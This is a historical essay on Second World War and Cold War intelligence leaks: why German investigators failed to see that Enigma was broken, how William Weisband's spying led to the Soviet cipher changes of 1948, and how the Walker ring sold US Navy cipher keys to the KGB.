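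In 1943–44, two captured Polish officers told a German army codebreaker that their colleagues had read Enigma before the war. He did not ask how they had done it. Other German analysts attributed the Polish success to careless operators who had sent several messages on the same setting, and assumed that the danger had passed.

Meyer takes much of this from postwar interrogations, and the witnesses disagree about what the prisoners said and when. But they agree on the main point, that German codebreakers had reason to believe someone had read Enigma before.

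### The navy's inquiry of October 1941

The German navy apparently did not know about the Wicher evidence. Its own major inquiry began in September 1941, after Karl Dönitz, the commander of the U-boats, noticed that convoys were evading his patrol lines. The naval staff assured him on 19 September that the cipher could not have been broken. On 28 September he learned that a British submarine had surprised two U-boats at a refuelling point in the Cape Verde Islands, and he told the staff that the cause must be either the ciphers or treason.

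The staff picked out four suspicious cases and looked for the likeliest explanation of each. The Naval Submarine League's digest sets out their reasoning:

| Evidence | Explanation the staff preferred |
|---|---|
| On 6 September a British message placed U-boats in the South Atlantic, though they were keeping radio silence on the way there | The boats had radioed their positions west of Spain, and one had sunk a tanker |
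| A British submarine appeared at the Cape Verde rendezvous | A single submarine hardly suggested a trap for three U-boats, so it was probably scouting for supply points |
| The British captured the supply ship Gedania and the submarine U-570 | Both crews had time to destroy the most important codebooks, and the key words changed daily |
| On 17 September a British order routed shipping as if the British knew where the U-boats patrolled | Sightings, direction finding and good staff work could explain it, but so could treason |

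Each of these explanations was reasonable, but judging the incidents one at a time hid their combined weight. Suppose each incident was twice as likely if the British were reading the cipher as if they were not. Four independent incidents would then multiply the odds of a break by 16. Even so, an officer who started with odds of 100 to 1 against a break would have put the chance at only about one in seven, so the staff's confidence in Enigma could survive a good deal of evidence.

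The convoys' success was just as hard to interpret. All 15 Allied convoys in October evaded the U-boats, although the full month's record came too late for the report of 24 October. If the U-boats normally found a quarter of convoys, roughly as they later did without useful decrypts, all 15 would escape by chance about one time in 75. But Dönitz had fewer U-boats in 1941. If they normally found only one convoy in ten, all 15 would escape by chance about one time in five.

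Although the staff cleared the cipher, their inquiry caused problems for Hut 8. The loss of U-570 made the planned move to Triton, the U-boat cipher that Bletchley called Shark, seem more urgent. The staff also restricted Triton to eight naval commands and six U-boat flotillas. The plan dated from at least the spring of 1941, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's version of Smith's article, so the change still counts as precautionary, but the mistaken inquiry may well have hastened it.

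### Radar, treason and captured keys in 1943

Dönitz became suspicious again in February 1943, but the naval staff again judged the cipher safe and turned their attention to Allied radar. The U-boats' successes in March reassured him, and after the heavy losses of May he too concentrated on radar. This explanation was convincing because the Allies really were using radar to find submarines. The Germans dismissed persistent rumours that the Allies were reading their codes as propaganda aimed at the U-boat crews.

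On 10 August a much more direct warning arrived through Switzerland. The Abwehr, German military intelligence, reported that the Allies had been deciphering orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all of them. It said the source was a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. The blog article on the case leaves open whether this person was an Abwehr agent or had simply talked to the Swiss. Meyer writes that the Abwehr considered the source its best in Washington.

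The navy's security experts replied that continuous reading was impossible. But they thought the Allies might have taken cipher papers from a sinking U-boat, so they ordered an emergency key change under the codeword Andromeda. For such a change, every holder of the machine opened a sealed envelope and used the word inside to alter the printed keys. A British history of the work on naval Enigma gives the example DANZIG. For the D, the operator added 4 to each rotor number, with 1 following 8, so rotors 2, 7 and 5 became 6, 3 and 1. Other letters were used to alter the ring and plugboard settings.

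Anyone who had stolen the printed key would then have had to try 8 rotor orders and 26 plugboard arrangements, which was still far easier than starting without a key. The measure did even less to hinder codebreakers who worked out each day's key from cribs. The navy later accepted that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but according to Meyer, it still assumed that they could have done so only with captured or betrayed keys.

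### The discoveries of 1944

In 1944 the German navy told Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein to study whether Enigma could resist attack. Within a few months he showed that a codebreaker could find the key from a crib of 50 letters, according to Meyer, or 25, according to the blog article. The navy decorated Frowein and ordered new rotors, but too late to matter. Earlier investigators had asked whether a break was the most likely explanation for a suspicious incident. Because Frowein studied the machine itself, his result could not be explained away by radar or a traitor.

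The army had also become more worried. Its codebreakers' war diary for 1944 describes the navy's Enigma procedures as "totally inadequate from the point of view of security". The codebreakers thought even the army's Enigma was vulnerable if operators sent four messages on the same setting and the enemy had enough machinery. Yet they also spent months on the possibility of treason. Among other things, they worried that a disloyal clerk could secretly agree message settings with the Allies, and they calculated that five such settings would reveal the day's key.

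Meyer concludes that from 1943 the Germans acted as if they knew about a large Allied attack on Enigma. They moved messages to landlines, divided radio traffic among more keys and forbade some users to send secret information by Enigma. In late 1942 the air force's chief signals officer, General Martini, had already called the machine only 50 percent secure. Meyer uses this evidence to challenge the official doctrine that a codebreaking success ends once the enemy learns of it.

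Meyer's evidence shows that suspicion alone does not always end a codebreaking advantage. It is weaker as proof that the Germans knew Enigma had been broken, because many of these precautions would make sense for any army losing machines and key lists in battle. The Germans also never made the simple changes that Meyer notes would have made Enigma unreadable. They sent some of their most secret messages by cipher teleprinter instead, a system they trusted completely but the Allies were also reading.

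### How Britain came to replace Naval Cypher No. 3

The British had a similar leak. From late October 1941, Dönitz used decrypts of British naval messages to place U-boats in the path of convoys. Naval Cypher No. 3 became the most important source. After the convoy losses of March 1943, the Allies examined the cipher, correctly concluded that the Germans were reading it, and replaced it in June. The British were slow to act, since the B-Dienst had been reading the cipher for well over a year, and Meyer describes the Royal Navy as reluctant to change its codes.

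The British could check their suspicions because Hut 8 had been reading Shark again since December 1942. Analysts could compare British convoy messages with the orders that Dönitz sent soon afterwards. If a U-boat line moved to meet a convoy just after the Admiralty had rerouted it, they had grounds to suspect that the Germans were reading the British cipher. Enigma decrypts probably provided the decisive evidence, although Smith credits the discovery only to British naval intelligence.

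In principle, the B-Dienst could have run the same check in reverse. Its former head, Heinz Bonatz, still believed in 1970 that Enigma had been secure, partly because he thought his codebreakers would have noticed any Allied success in the British messages they read. But the British, who could read the cipher used for Dönitz's orders, encrypted Ultra with one-time pads, which the B-Dienst could not solve. A convoy order in Naval Cypher No. 3 might reveal that the Admiralty knew where the U-boats were, as the message of 6 September 1941 had, but not how it had found out.

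Meyer gives two more cases in which the Allies changed their ciphers after getting hard evidence. In 1942 the British captured a German radio reconnaissance company in North Africa, and the British army then changed all its systems. When the Americans discovered that the Germans had been reading messages from the US military attaché in Cairo, they gave him a cipher machine.

### How well Smith's explanations fit

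Smith compares the German navy with the US Navy while the Walker ring was selling the Americans' cipher keys. The Americans also had warnings. Soviet intelligence ships kept appearing at the right place and time to watch exercises and weapons tests, and Soviet ships and aircraft improved faster than expected. From the early 1970s Richard Haver, an experienced analyst of the Soviet navy, privately wondered whether American communications were secure, but he had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless talk, or routine movements from which the Soviets could have guessed what was coming.

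Single incidents were as hard for the Americans to interpret as they had been for Dönitz. In North Vietnam, guards moved the prisoners out of the Son Tay camp several weeks before American troops raided it. Smith asks whether the Soviets had read about the raid and warned their allies. But he notes that the Soviets might not have risked such a valuable source, and that North Vietnam could have learned of the raid on its own.

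One of his explanations for the failure to suspect the ciphers is that the investigators were judging their own work. The German naval service that looked into Dönitz's complaints also supplied the ciphers, and NSA was responsible for the US Navy's. The German army's harsh verdict on naval procedures suggests that outsiders saw the weaknesses more clearly. But the army had also dropped the Wicher case, and Frowein, who found the flaw, was in the navy. The investigators' methods probably mattered as much as their independence. Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, finds that the German navy's investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously.

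The Germans divided their evidence among six main cryptologic organisations, which mostly did not cooperate, according to Weierud and Zabell (2019) in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*. They did not lack ability. In 1939 Erich Hüttenhain, a mathematician at the high command's cipher bureau, found that he could solve one of the new cipher teleprinters from a hundred letters without a crib.

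The high command's bureau knew about Wicher but not about the Abwehr's report from Washington, while the navy had the report but apparently not the Polish evidence. Anyone with both would have known that foreign codebreakers had broken Enigma once, and that a source in Washington said they were doing it again. Meyer blames a 1940 order from Hitler that limited secret information to those who needed it. The order was meant to stop leaks, much like the British restrictions on Ultra, but it also kept the Germans from recognising the leak from Washington.

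The cost of a replacement explains less about the German navy than about the American one, because the Germans had already managed to give their U-boats the four-rotor machine, along with new codebooks and keys. For the army and air force, cost is harder to separate from confidence in Enigma, since a replacement looks too expensive to people who think the existing system works. A rotor with adjustable notches was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000, which were nearly complete when the war ended.

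Smith also suggests that Germany's early difficulties with British codes made its navy overconfident. This fits poorly with the B-Dienst's successes, some of which Smith himself describes. His suggestion makes more sense for cipher machines. The Germans captured several British Typex machines without their rotors at Dunkirk and still could not read Typex messages. Meyer reports that, after the war, German codebreakers excused this failure by arguing that Enigma was unbreakable too.

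Smith thinks the most important reason may have been that people believed their ciphers were secure because they wanted to. This is difficult to test in wartime, when officers also had careers to protect and no easy replacement for their ciphers. Their views after the war are better evidence, because by then they had no ciphers to defend. When a Polish book claimed in 1967 that Polish codebreakers had solved Enigma, former German officers dismissed it as wishful thinking. They accepted the truth only after the British government confirmed it in 1974, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007).

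Pride may explain some of this, but Bonatz also could not believe that the Allies would have kept quiet about such a triumph for 25 years. The wartime investigators were right that breaking Enigma would take special machines on a large scale, but they mistakenly assumed that nobody would build them.

The American experts made almost the reverse mistake. NSA thought that most of the fleet's ciphers could withstand codebreaking, and Smith agrees that they probably could, but Walker was selling the keys. Smith proposed a permanent committee from several intelligence agencies to catch both kinds of failure by investigating any unexplained foreign activity that might point to a leak. Such a committee might have connected the Wicher papers with the Washington report in wartime Germany. It would have helped against Walker only if its members had been willing to suspect the people who handled the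 keys and had kept him from learning of their inquiries.

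## Spies who told the target it was being read: Black Friday, 1948

William Weisband, a Russian linguist at the US Army's codebreaking headquarters, passed documents about the American work on Soviet ciphers to Soviet intelligence. This gave the Soviet Union better information than German investigators had, who spent years trying to work out from setbacks at sea whether anyone was reading Enigma. During 1948 the Americans lost access to every important Soviet cipher system they had been reading.

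### What the Americans and British could read

American work on Soviet messages began while the Soviet Union was still an ally. The US Army set up a two-person Soviet section in February 1943 and the navy followed in July, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1995), a once-secret NSA history. By the end of the war the navy had 192 people on Soviet messages and the army almost 100. In August 1945 the American and British services agreed to attack Soviet ciphers together, in a project called Bourbon. The British supplied much of the codebreaking skill and the Americans most of the processing capacity. Both countries also learned about Soviet systems from captured German codebreakers.

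By 1948 the Army Security Agency (ASA) had broken messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. Hatch and Benson (2000), in *The SIGINT Background*, compare these results favourably with the successes of the Second World War. Benson and Schindler (2003), in *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*, count five top-secret systems and call them a "second ULTRA".

NSA removed most of Johnson's passage on Black Friday before releasing his book, so these comparisons are hard to check. The best outside evidence is an assessment of Weisband's material in which Soviet intelligence wrote that the Americans had acquired important data on where Soviet forces were stationed, how much various industries could produce, and Soviet work on atomic energy. But the assessment covers both broken ciphers and messages that Soviet institutions sent in plain language, so some of the industrial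 information may never have been in cipher.

### Weisband at Arlington Hall

Weisband told his employers that he was born in Egypt in 1908, though Benson and Schindler conclude that he was born in Russia. He emigrated to the United States in the 1920s. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, probably during a stay in Moscow (Gonzalez, 2020, *William Weisband*). He then worked as a courier in New York. In 1941 he began collecting secrets in California from Jones York, who worked for an aircraft maker. Weisband identified himself to York with half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple. He gave York about $250 for a camera, and York photographed documents such as the specifications of a new fighter.

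The army drafted Weisband in 1942 and sent him to Britain, North Africa and Italy, where he worked on ciphers with the French forces. In October 1944 he arrived at Arlington Hall, the army's codebreaking headquarters in Virginia. Frank Rowlett, a senior codebreaker there, had asked for a Russian linguist, and Colonel Harold Hayes, who knew Weisband from the Mediterranean, arranged the transfer. Rowlett later told Benson, who wrote an internal NSA history (1995), that Weisband came without the usual security check and that Hayes vouched for him instead. Weisband probably joined the Russian section in January 1945. In February a Soviet officer met him in New York and put him back to work as a spy.

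As one of the section's best linguists, Weisband was supposed to help anyone struggling with a Russian text, so he had an excuse to look at almost everything. A colleague remembered him as a "floorwalker". On 20 December 1946 he stood behind the codebreaker Meredith Gardner and watched him recover a list of atomic scientists from a wartime KGB telegram. In 1947 another codebreaker, Ray VanHouten, gave senior officials detailed briefings on which Soviet systems his unit had broken and which it hoped to break next. Weisband would approach VanHouten afterwards, while the charts were still out, and press him to explain how the solutions worked.

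In early 1948 Weisband asked for a monthly report on the codebreaking that was meant only for Hayes, who by then ran ASA. The analyst who had just taken over the report refused, but someone else had shown Weisband earlier issues. Nobody tracked documents closely. Benson's history, which draws on the memories of the codebreaker Cecil Phillips, suggests that Weisband could easily have taken papers home, photographed them and brought them back the next morning.

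The Soviet assessment confirms that Weisband delivered documents. According to the assessment, the Soviets received a large amount of "very valuable documentary material" from him over one year, and it prompted "defensive measures" that had considerably reduced American deciphering. His handlers had reason to exaggerate his importance, but they were writing for their superiors and had no reason to mislead the Americans.

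Gonzalez dates this assessment to 1949, while Benson and Schindler date it to 1948. The difference matters because Weisband had been in the Russian section since early 1945. If 1949 is right, the year in which he supplied documents began in about 1948, which would explain why the Americans had three years to build up their access before losing it. Benson and Schindler write that Weisband passed information regularly after February 1945, but they do not explain why Moscow would then have waited so long.

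### What Moscow changed

Soviet diplomats had used one-time pads since Britain exposed its reading of their telegrams in 1927. In 1948 Moscow tightened the communications of the armed forces, police and ministries as well:

| Change | Effect on the codebreakers |
|---|---|
| One-time pads on high-level military networks | No solution by analysis unless the Soviets misused the pads |
| Landlines for enciphered messages wherever possible | Fewer messages for radio stations to intercept |
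| Dummy messages on military, naval and police radio links | No way to tell how much real traffic there was |
| Rotating callsigns, frequencies and schedules | Harder to work out who was transmitting |
| Almost no chatter between radio operators | Fewer plain-language clues |
| Scrambling machines on military and ministry telephones | Fewer intelligible calls |

These changes hindered the codebreakers, the traffic analysts and the people who listened to operators' conversations, all at about the same time. Benson found the August 1948 order on landlines in a US Navy study. PuzzCulture's *Puzzle History*, a popular account based on Stephen Budiansky's book *Code Warriors*, describes the dummy messages. Real messages returned to the radio links the following spring, in much better ciphers.

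### One day or several months

StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2003) says the Soviet Union and its allies changed all their codes and ciphers on 29 October 1948, the date NSA also gives in its history for new employees. PuzzCulture gives 1 November. Benson came across another version inside NSA, in which the Americans read Soviet diplomatic messages until 20 December 1949, a Tuesday, and then permanently lost the ability to do so.

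Hatch and Benson write that the losses took several months and that none happened at the end of a week. The documents support the first claim. In July 1948 Weisband asked his Soviet handler to have Moscow change its ciphers more slowly, because he feared exposure. The order on landlines followed in August. The navy's study of the Soviet changes is dated 26 October, three days before the supposed Black Friday.

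There may still have been one especially bad weekend. The two dates, Friday 29 October and Monday 1 November, could refer to the last day of normal traffic and the first day of silence. On 15 November the director of GCHQ, Bletchley Park's successor, wrote to Hayes about the sudden disappearance of high-grade traffic. He probably would not have described a slow decline over the summer that way. Most likely, a series of losses began in the middle of the year and a much larger one followed at the end of October.

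### Weisband, Philby or Soviet caution

American investigators initially decided that there had been no leak. Rowlett recalled in 1965 that the army and navy had investigated the losses at once and concluded that Soviet security staff had noticed the weaknesses in their own ciphers. Benson found no record of that inquiry, but the navy study of October 1948 also found no clear evidence of a leak and described the changes as reasonable security measures.

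Rowlett did not believe it, and neither did Carter Clarke, who took over ASA in 1949. Clarke thought the Soviets changed their systems every time Arlington Hall broke into them. Phillips's review of the lost systems fits Clarke's view, since several disappeared soon after the Americans began to exploit them or just before they were ready to. Benson therefore has little doubt that Weisband played a part, but he cautions that none of the changes can be "absolutely attributed" to him.

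Historians have since gained access to Soviet records, including the assessment of Weisband's material and his request of July 1948. The request makes little sense unless he believed his reports were causing the changes. The records are strong evidence that Moscow knew its messages were being read when it made the changes. Soviet security staff may also have had improvements under way already, since printing and distributing pads for so many military users takes time, and it would have been hard to start from nothing in early 1948 and finish by November.

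Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for the KGB, is a weaker suspect. Johnson calls him and his fellow spies Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean the obvious suspects, since they could have known the outlines of the American attack on Soviet ciphers, but adds that they did not know the technical details. Philby's predecessor, Peter Dwyer, was still Britain's Secret Service representative in Washington in April 1949, and Philby arrived that autumn, about a year after the big changes. Some books say Philby looked over Gardner's shoulder as the list of atomic scientists emerged, but Gardner told Benson that it was Weisband. Philby did learn about Venona, the project to decrypt wartime Soviet telegrams, and used what he knew to protect other spies.

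The FBI reached Weisband only in April 1950, when York identified him as his former contact. He denied everything. The Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), which had taken charge of national codebreaking in 1949, suspended him in May, and a court later sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt of a grand jury. The government never charged him with espionage because a trial would have revealed more about its codebreaking.

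### Did the loss leave Washington blind in Korea?

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and Washington had no warning. Gonzalez blames Weisband. She argues that if the Americans had still been reading Soviet messages, they would most likely have noticed the large shipments of supplies to North Korea and might have had time to prevent the war. Benson and Schindler also link the surprise to the loss of the Soviet ciphers, but do not suggest that decrypts would have prevented the war.

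Enciphered Soviet messages may well have contained useful evidence, but few people in Washington were looking for it. The United States had left South Korea outside the area it planned to defend in the Pacific. According to Hatch and Benson, the board that set codebreaking priorities kept two lists, the first for subjects of greatest concern and the second for subjects of high importance. In the month before the invasion of South Korea, Japan and Korea together were item 15 on the second list.

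AFSA had the equivalent of two people working on North Korean messages, compared with 83 analysts on China. Its interceptors began picking up some North Korean messages in May 1949 because the senders used Soviet radio procedures, but the interceptors stopped once analysts realised the senders were not Soviet. A small study of North Korean messages began in April 1950. When the war started, it had collected about 200 messages and processed none of them.

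Soviet traffic that the Americans could still follow also contained two hints. After 21 February 1950 a Soviet interception network near Vladivostok listened much more closely to South Korean communications, and on 15 May it suddenly stopped. From February the Soviet Union also shipped large quantities of bandages and medicines to North Korea and Manchuria. Analysts saw the importance of these signs only after the invasion. This weakens Gonzalez's argument, because Washington had evidence of unusual supplies and did not act on it. But decrypts of Soviet military messages might have provided reports of tanks and artillery, which would have been harder to overlook.

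In 1952 AFSA went back through the intercepts from June 1950 that it had never processed and found none that would have warned of the Korean War. One of the earliest messages about the war was dated 27 June, and AFSA did not translate it until October. This suggests that more linguists in June 1950 would not have helped much, but it doesn't show what Soviet military messages would have revealed, because the Americans could no longer read them.

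Even those ciphers might not have carried the decision to invade, because Stalin approved the plan in messages through his ambassador in Pyongyang, and Soviet diplomats used one-time pads. The losses of 1948 probably reduced Washington's chance of seeing the military build-up, but Gonzalez's larger claim holds only if officials would also have taken Korea seriously and found a way to deter the attack.

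### What survived

Moscow learned about Venona early, since Weisband had passed on what he saw at Gardner's desk, according to the KGB officer Yuri Modin, but it could not change the telegrams that the Americans had already recorded. The project produced many of its best results after Black Friday. Investigators identified the Soviet spy Judith Coplon in February 1949, the atomic physicist Klaus Fuchs in August 1949 and Julius Rosenberg in June 1950. That month the FBI agent Robert Lamphere listed 64 cover names that he could match to people, at least tentatively, and 206 that he could not. By the end of 1952 Gardner had translated all the readable KGB telegrams sent between New York and Moscow in 1944 and early 1945.

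The KGB could only warn the people named in the old messages. Philby warned Maclean, who fled to Moscow in 1951. In 1949 the FBI identified Amadeo Sabatini, Weisband's successor as York's contact, from the Venona telegrams. Sabatini led agents to York, whom Venona had also exposed, and York named Weisband. Weisband had asked the KGB for asylum, but Moscow did not agree until April 1950, too late to save him.

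The other main source to survive was traffic that the Soviets never enciphered. Many organisations sent ordinary messages by radioprinter, a teleprinter connected by radio. ASA and the navy received just over $200,000 to develop equipment to intercept these messages, and engineers built the receivers in the basement of Arlington Hall. The machines produced so much Russian text that the agencies searched universities for linguists. Analysts discovered from the messages that the Soviet Union was sending Mao's forces American equipment it had received during the Second World War.

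By June 1948 Weisband was deputy head of the group that scanned plain-language Soviet messages, and by December the group had about 55 people. The Soviet assessment mentions the American work on such messages, so Moscow knew about it and still left much of the traffic unenciphered. This was probably because enciphering it would have meant supplying keys and trained clerks to a huge number of offices, and a single message about a shipment or a factory must have seemed harmless. The Americans got useful intelligence by collecting thousands of these messages.

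High-grade Soviet systems remained unread for much longer. Hatch and Benson write that the codebreakers had not recovered by the time of the Korean War. NSA estimated that it took six years even to begin recovering the lost ground, which would be until about 1954 and some seven times as long as the U-boat blackout. The most secure systems apparently stayed unread for most of the 1950s, though NSA has never published a full account of which systems it recovered and when. In 1956 a committee under the navy captain Jack Holtwick was arguing for a massive computer attack that would cost about $5 million a year, and in 1957 a panel of outside scientists was pessimistic about the long-term chances of success.

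### The Berlin tunnel and the undersea cable

As the Soviets moved messages from radio to landlines, the CIA and the British Secret Intelligence Service dug a tunnel from the American sector of Berlin into the Soviet sector and tapped three cables used by Soviet forces in Germany. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the KGB, had attended the planning talks in December 1953 and told Moscow about the project before the digging began.

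The KGB let the taps run anyway, from May 1955 to April 1956. It told very few people and let Soviet officers keep using the lines. There is no evidence that it fed false information into the cables, so the West seems to have collected mostly genuine conversations. Few people in London and Washington knew about the tunnel, and if Soviet troops had dug it up at once, investigators might soon have identified Blake. He continued to spy until 1961, when information from a Polish defector led to his arrest.

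Ronald Pelton had worked in NSA's office for Soviet cipher systems. He resigned in July 1979, three months after filing for bankruptcy, and telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1980. Because he had already left NSA, he could offer much less in the future than Walker. Pelton sold what he knew about American work on Soviet messages, whereas Walker sold keys to American ones. He took no documents but had an almost photographic memory. KGB officers questioned him in Vienna for about 44 hours in 1980 and met him there again in 1983. He had asked for $400,000 and received $35,000.

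Among other things, Pelton told the Soviets that the Americans had tapped a Soviet military cable on the seabed of the Sea of Okhotsk. He may not have known exactly where the tap was, since he later marked the wrong spot on a map for the FBI. Soviet ships nevertheless found and removed the recording equipment in 1981. The Americans knew they had lost it but did not identify Pelton until 1985, after the KGB officer Vitaly Yurchenko defected and described a former NSA employee. Colleagues then recognised Pelton's voice on a recording of his call to the Soviet embassy.

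### When a warned target acts

A government that learns from a spy that others are reading its messages has to weigh the damage from doing nothing against the cost of a change and the risk to the spy. If the reading does damage L each month and would otherwise continue for m months, a change is worthwhile when

L × m > C + p × V

Here C is the cost of the change, V is the value of what the spy could still deliver, and p is the extra chance that the change will expose him. Suppose the codebreaking does 2 units of damage a month and would continue for two more years, for a total of 48. If the change costs 10 and the spy is worth 100, the government should change its ciphers unless doing so would raise the chance of exposing him by more than 38 percentage points, since (48 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.38.

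The damage in 1948 was very large because the Americans had been reading messages from armed forces across the Soviet Union, and the blockade of Berlin had raised the risk of war. Moscow could present the cipher changes as an ordinary precaution, and the first American investigators accepted this explanation. Weisband was still at risk. Around the end of 1948, ASA divided its Soviet work into closed compartments, partly because it suspected a spy, and he lost access to much of it.

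Pelton had already left NSA and could tell the KGB only what he remembered. He had almost no future value as a source, so the Soviets had little reason to leave the tap in place to protect him. Leaving the unenciphered radioprinter traffic open to the Americans would have done the Soviets too much harm, whatever the risk to Weisband in closing it off.

This calculation assumes that the target acts as a single decision-maker, and the Berlin tunnel shows that this can be wrong. The KGB benefited from keeping Blake in place, while most of the damage from the taps fell on the Soviet army, which did not know about them. In 1948 state security officers both ran Weisband and carried out the defensive measures, so they had more reason to protect the ciphers than the KGB had to protect the army's cables in Berlin. The KGB also had to wait until finding the tunnel was less likely to expose Blake. Heavy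 rain damaged the cables in April 1956, which gave Soviet signals troops an innocent reason to dig. They found the tunnel on the night of 21 April, with the weather as a cover story.

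## Stolen keys and rigged machines: advantages that outlast cipher changes

The cipher changes of 1948 shut out the Americans, who had been solving Soviet systems by analysis, but the same changes would not necessarily have stopped someone stealing the keys. A navy that changes its keys every day has to send the new ones to its ships and radio stations in advance, and a thief who works in one of those stations receives them too. From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union used stolen keys to read US Navy messages. Someone who has secretly helped design the cipher machine does not even need to steal the keys. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence jointly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged machines to governments around the world.

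### What a stolen key was worth

The Soviet operation centred on the KW-7, an electronic cipher machine that NSA developed around 1960. About 38,000 were built for the American armed forces, NATO and several foreign ministries, according to Crypto Museum's *KW-7*. Each day the operator set a new key by plugging 30 cables into 30 sockets in the order given on a printed list. Anyone with the list could do this in a few minutes. The cables could be arranged in 30 × 29 × 28 × … × 1, or about 2.7 × 10³², ways, and a device testing a billion of them every second would need more than eight million billion years to try them all. Some arrangements may have been equivalent, and codebreakers look for shortcuts, but nobody could have found the key by trial and error.

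The KW-7 also began each message with random characters, so that two messages sent on the same daily key were enciphered differently. The receiving machine used these characters to synchronize with the sender. An interceptor who had a KW-7, the day's key and a recording of the whole transmission could presumably have done the same.

### What Walker and Whitworth could reach

In October 1967 John Walker was a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia, and was short of money because his bar was doing badly. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010), he drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington with secret papers and offered to spy for cash. One paper listed the next month's settings for the KL-47, a rotor cipher machine. Boris Solomatin, the KGB's station chief, compared its markings with those on documents from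 another spy and decided it was genuine. Unusually, he talked to Walker himself, for two hours, and paid him a few thousand dollars.

Walker later brought in Jerry Whitworth, a navy radioman and friend. According to *Decade of the Spy*, an official American account, Walker first told him in 1974 that the buyers would be criminals, and Whitworth learned only later that he was working for the KGB. He re-enlisted and was supplying material by the summer of 1975. This allowed Walker to retire from the navy in 1976 and act as the ring's manager and courier. The two men's postings determined what the Soviets received:

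| Spy and posting | Access and obstacles |
|---|---|
| Walker, submarine force headquarters, Norfolk, from 1967 | KL-47 and KW-7 key lists, and hundreds of messages per watch |
| Walker, training post, San Diego | Mainly a classified library, with Marine guards at the checkpoints |
| Walker, supply ship Niagara Falls, early 1970s | Probably the navy's cipher settings for the Vietnam war zone, but long journeys to deliver them |
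| Whitworth, Niagara Falls, later in the 1970s | Walker's old job, and possibly Whitworth's best material |
| Whitworth, communications centre, Alameda | Little privacy for photography, so he worked in a van in a nearby car park |
| Whitworth, aircraft carrier Enterprise, until October 1983 | A stack of documents a foot high, which he took with him when he left the navy |

Johnson says the ring sold keys for the KL-47, the KW-7, the KG-13 and the KW-37, which protected broadcasts to the fleet. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the ring also sold keys for the KY-8 and KG-14, and information about the newest American secure telephone.

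Walker and Whitworth could copy the key cards without breaking into a safe. The person in charge of the keys had 72 hours to destroy each one after it expired, and the two men made their copies before the cards were destroyed. Copying left the cards in place for the next inspection, whereas a missing card might have started an investigation. *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) includes the abstract of a thesis by Laura Heath, a US Army major, on the broadcasts that carried operational orders to ships at sea. She found that the navy's audits could not have detected illicit copying even in theory. Far too many people had access to the keys, and so many organisations shared responsibility for security that gaps opened between them. Checks on staff were no better, and Walker forged the papers that renewed his own clearance.

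Keys were also easier to smuggle than messages, which mattered because at first everything Walker left for the KGB had to fit inside a drink can. He estimated that photographing just 20 messages per watch would have used more than 100 rolls of film in six months. But a few frames could hold a key list that could be used to decrypt every message on a network for weeks.

### The machines and the capture of USS Pueblo

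The Soviets also needed the machines, or enough information to build copies. For the KL-47, they needed its rotor wiring. Crypto Museum's *TSEC/KL-7*, which describes a compatible machine, notes that the wiring differed between groups of users and changed regularly. New wiring would have been a serious setback for an analyst, but the KGB gave Walker an electronic device to read the wiring of new rotors when they arrived.

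The KW-7 is a more disputed case. On 23 January 1968 North Korea seized the American intelligence ship USS Pueblo with two KW-7s on board. The crew believed they had wrecked one, but they had only thrown the other's circuit boards against a wall. The historian Mitchell Lerner found that within two days a North Korean aircraft left for Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship.

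Oleg Kalugin, the KGB officer who first managed Walker, later claimed that Moscow had asked North Korea to capture the ship because it wanted a machine to use with Walker's keys. This is possible, but Moscow would have had little time to arrange it, because Walker had delivered a KW-7 key list only in early January. Solomatin, Kalugin and Walker all said that Walker first approached the Soviets in October 1967. Kalugin's claim would be impossible if *Decade of the Spy* were right that the approach came in late 1968.

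There are better reasons to doubt Kalugin's claim, which rests mainly on his own word. Crypto Museum cites evidence that American forces had already lost intact KW-7s in Vietnam, and that these had almost certainly reached the Soviet Union. Solomatin said that Walker and Whitworth supplied technical drawings from which the KGB built a working copy, and Walker admitted this to the FBI. Moscow may well have welcomed the Pueblo's machines and manuals, but it probably could have managed without them.

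The Americans knew they had lost the machines. In a February 1969 damage assessment, the assessors assumed that the North Koreans had repaired a KW-7 and shared what they learned with the Soviets. They were not very worried, because NSA had designed the machine for use near the front, where an enemy might capture it, and the messages should have been safe as long as the keys stayed secret. According to the naval history site Station HYPO, NSA therefore kept the KW-7, issued a modified version and relied on the daily change of key. Walker sold the Soviets the manual that described the modifications.

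The assessors' reasoning was sound, since a standard principle of cipher design is that a system should stay secure even if its machines are captured. But they were responding only to the theft they knew about. If a target learns of only one of two leaks, its changes can leave an eavesdropper's access intact. The same applied in the late 1970s, when a punched-card reader replaced the plug-in cables on many KW-7s. The cards prevented wiring mistakes and may have allowed more possible keys, but the people who received the cards could still copy them.

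### Why the Soviets read old messages

Most of the stolen keys had expired before Walker delivered them to the KGB. Johnson writes that Walker generally handed them over months later through dead drops, hiding places where a spy leaves material for his handlers to collect. The KGB's plan allowed for only two drops a year. If Walker copied a key every day and delivered the batch every six months, the average key would have been three months old on delivery. The KGB still had to find the matching recordings and decipher them.

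It is less clear whether the ring also regularly supplied future keys. Walker's first delivery contained some. He later said the KGB had advised him to avoid them because the navy guarded future lists much more closely than old ones. He also said he had provided KW-7 lists only for random future dates, which does not fit Johnson's account of an operation built around used keys. The U.S. Naval Institute doubts that many commentators believe Walker's version. Even if he took every future list he could find, two deliveries a year would have let the Soviets read current messages for only a couple of months.

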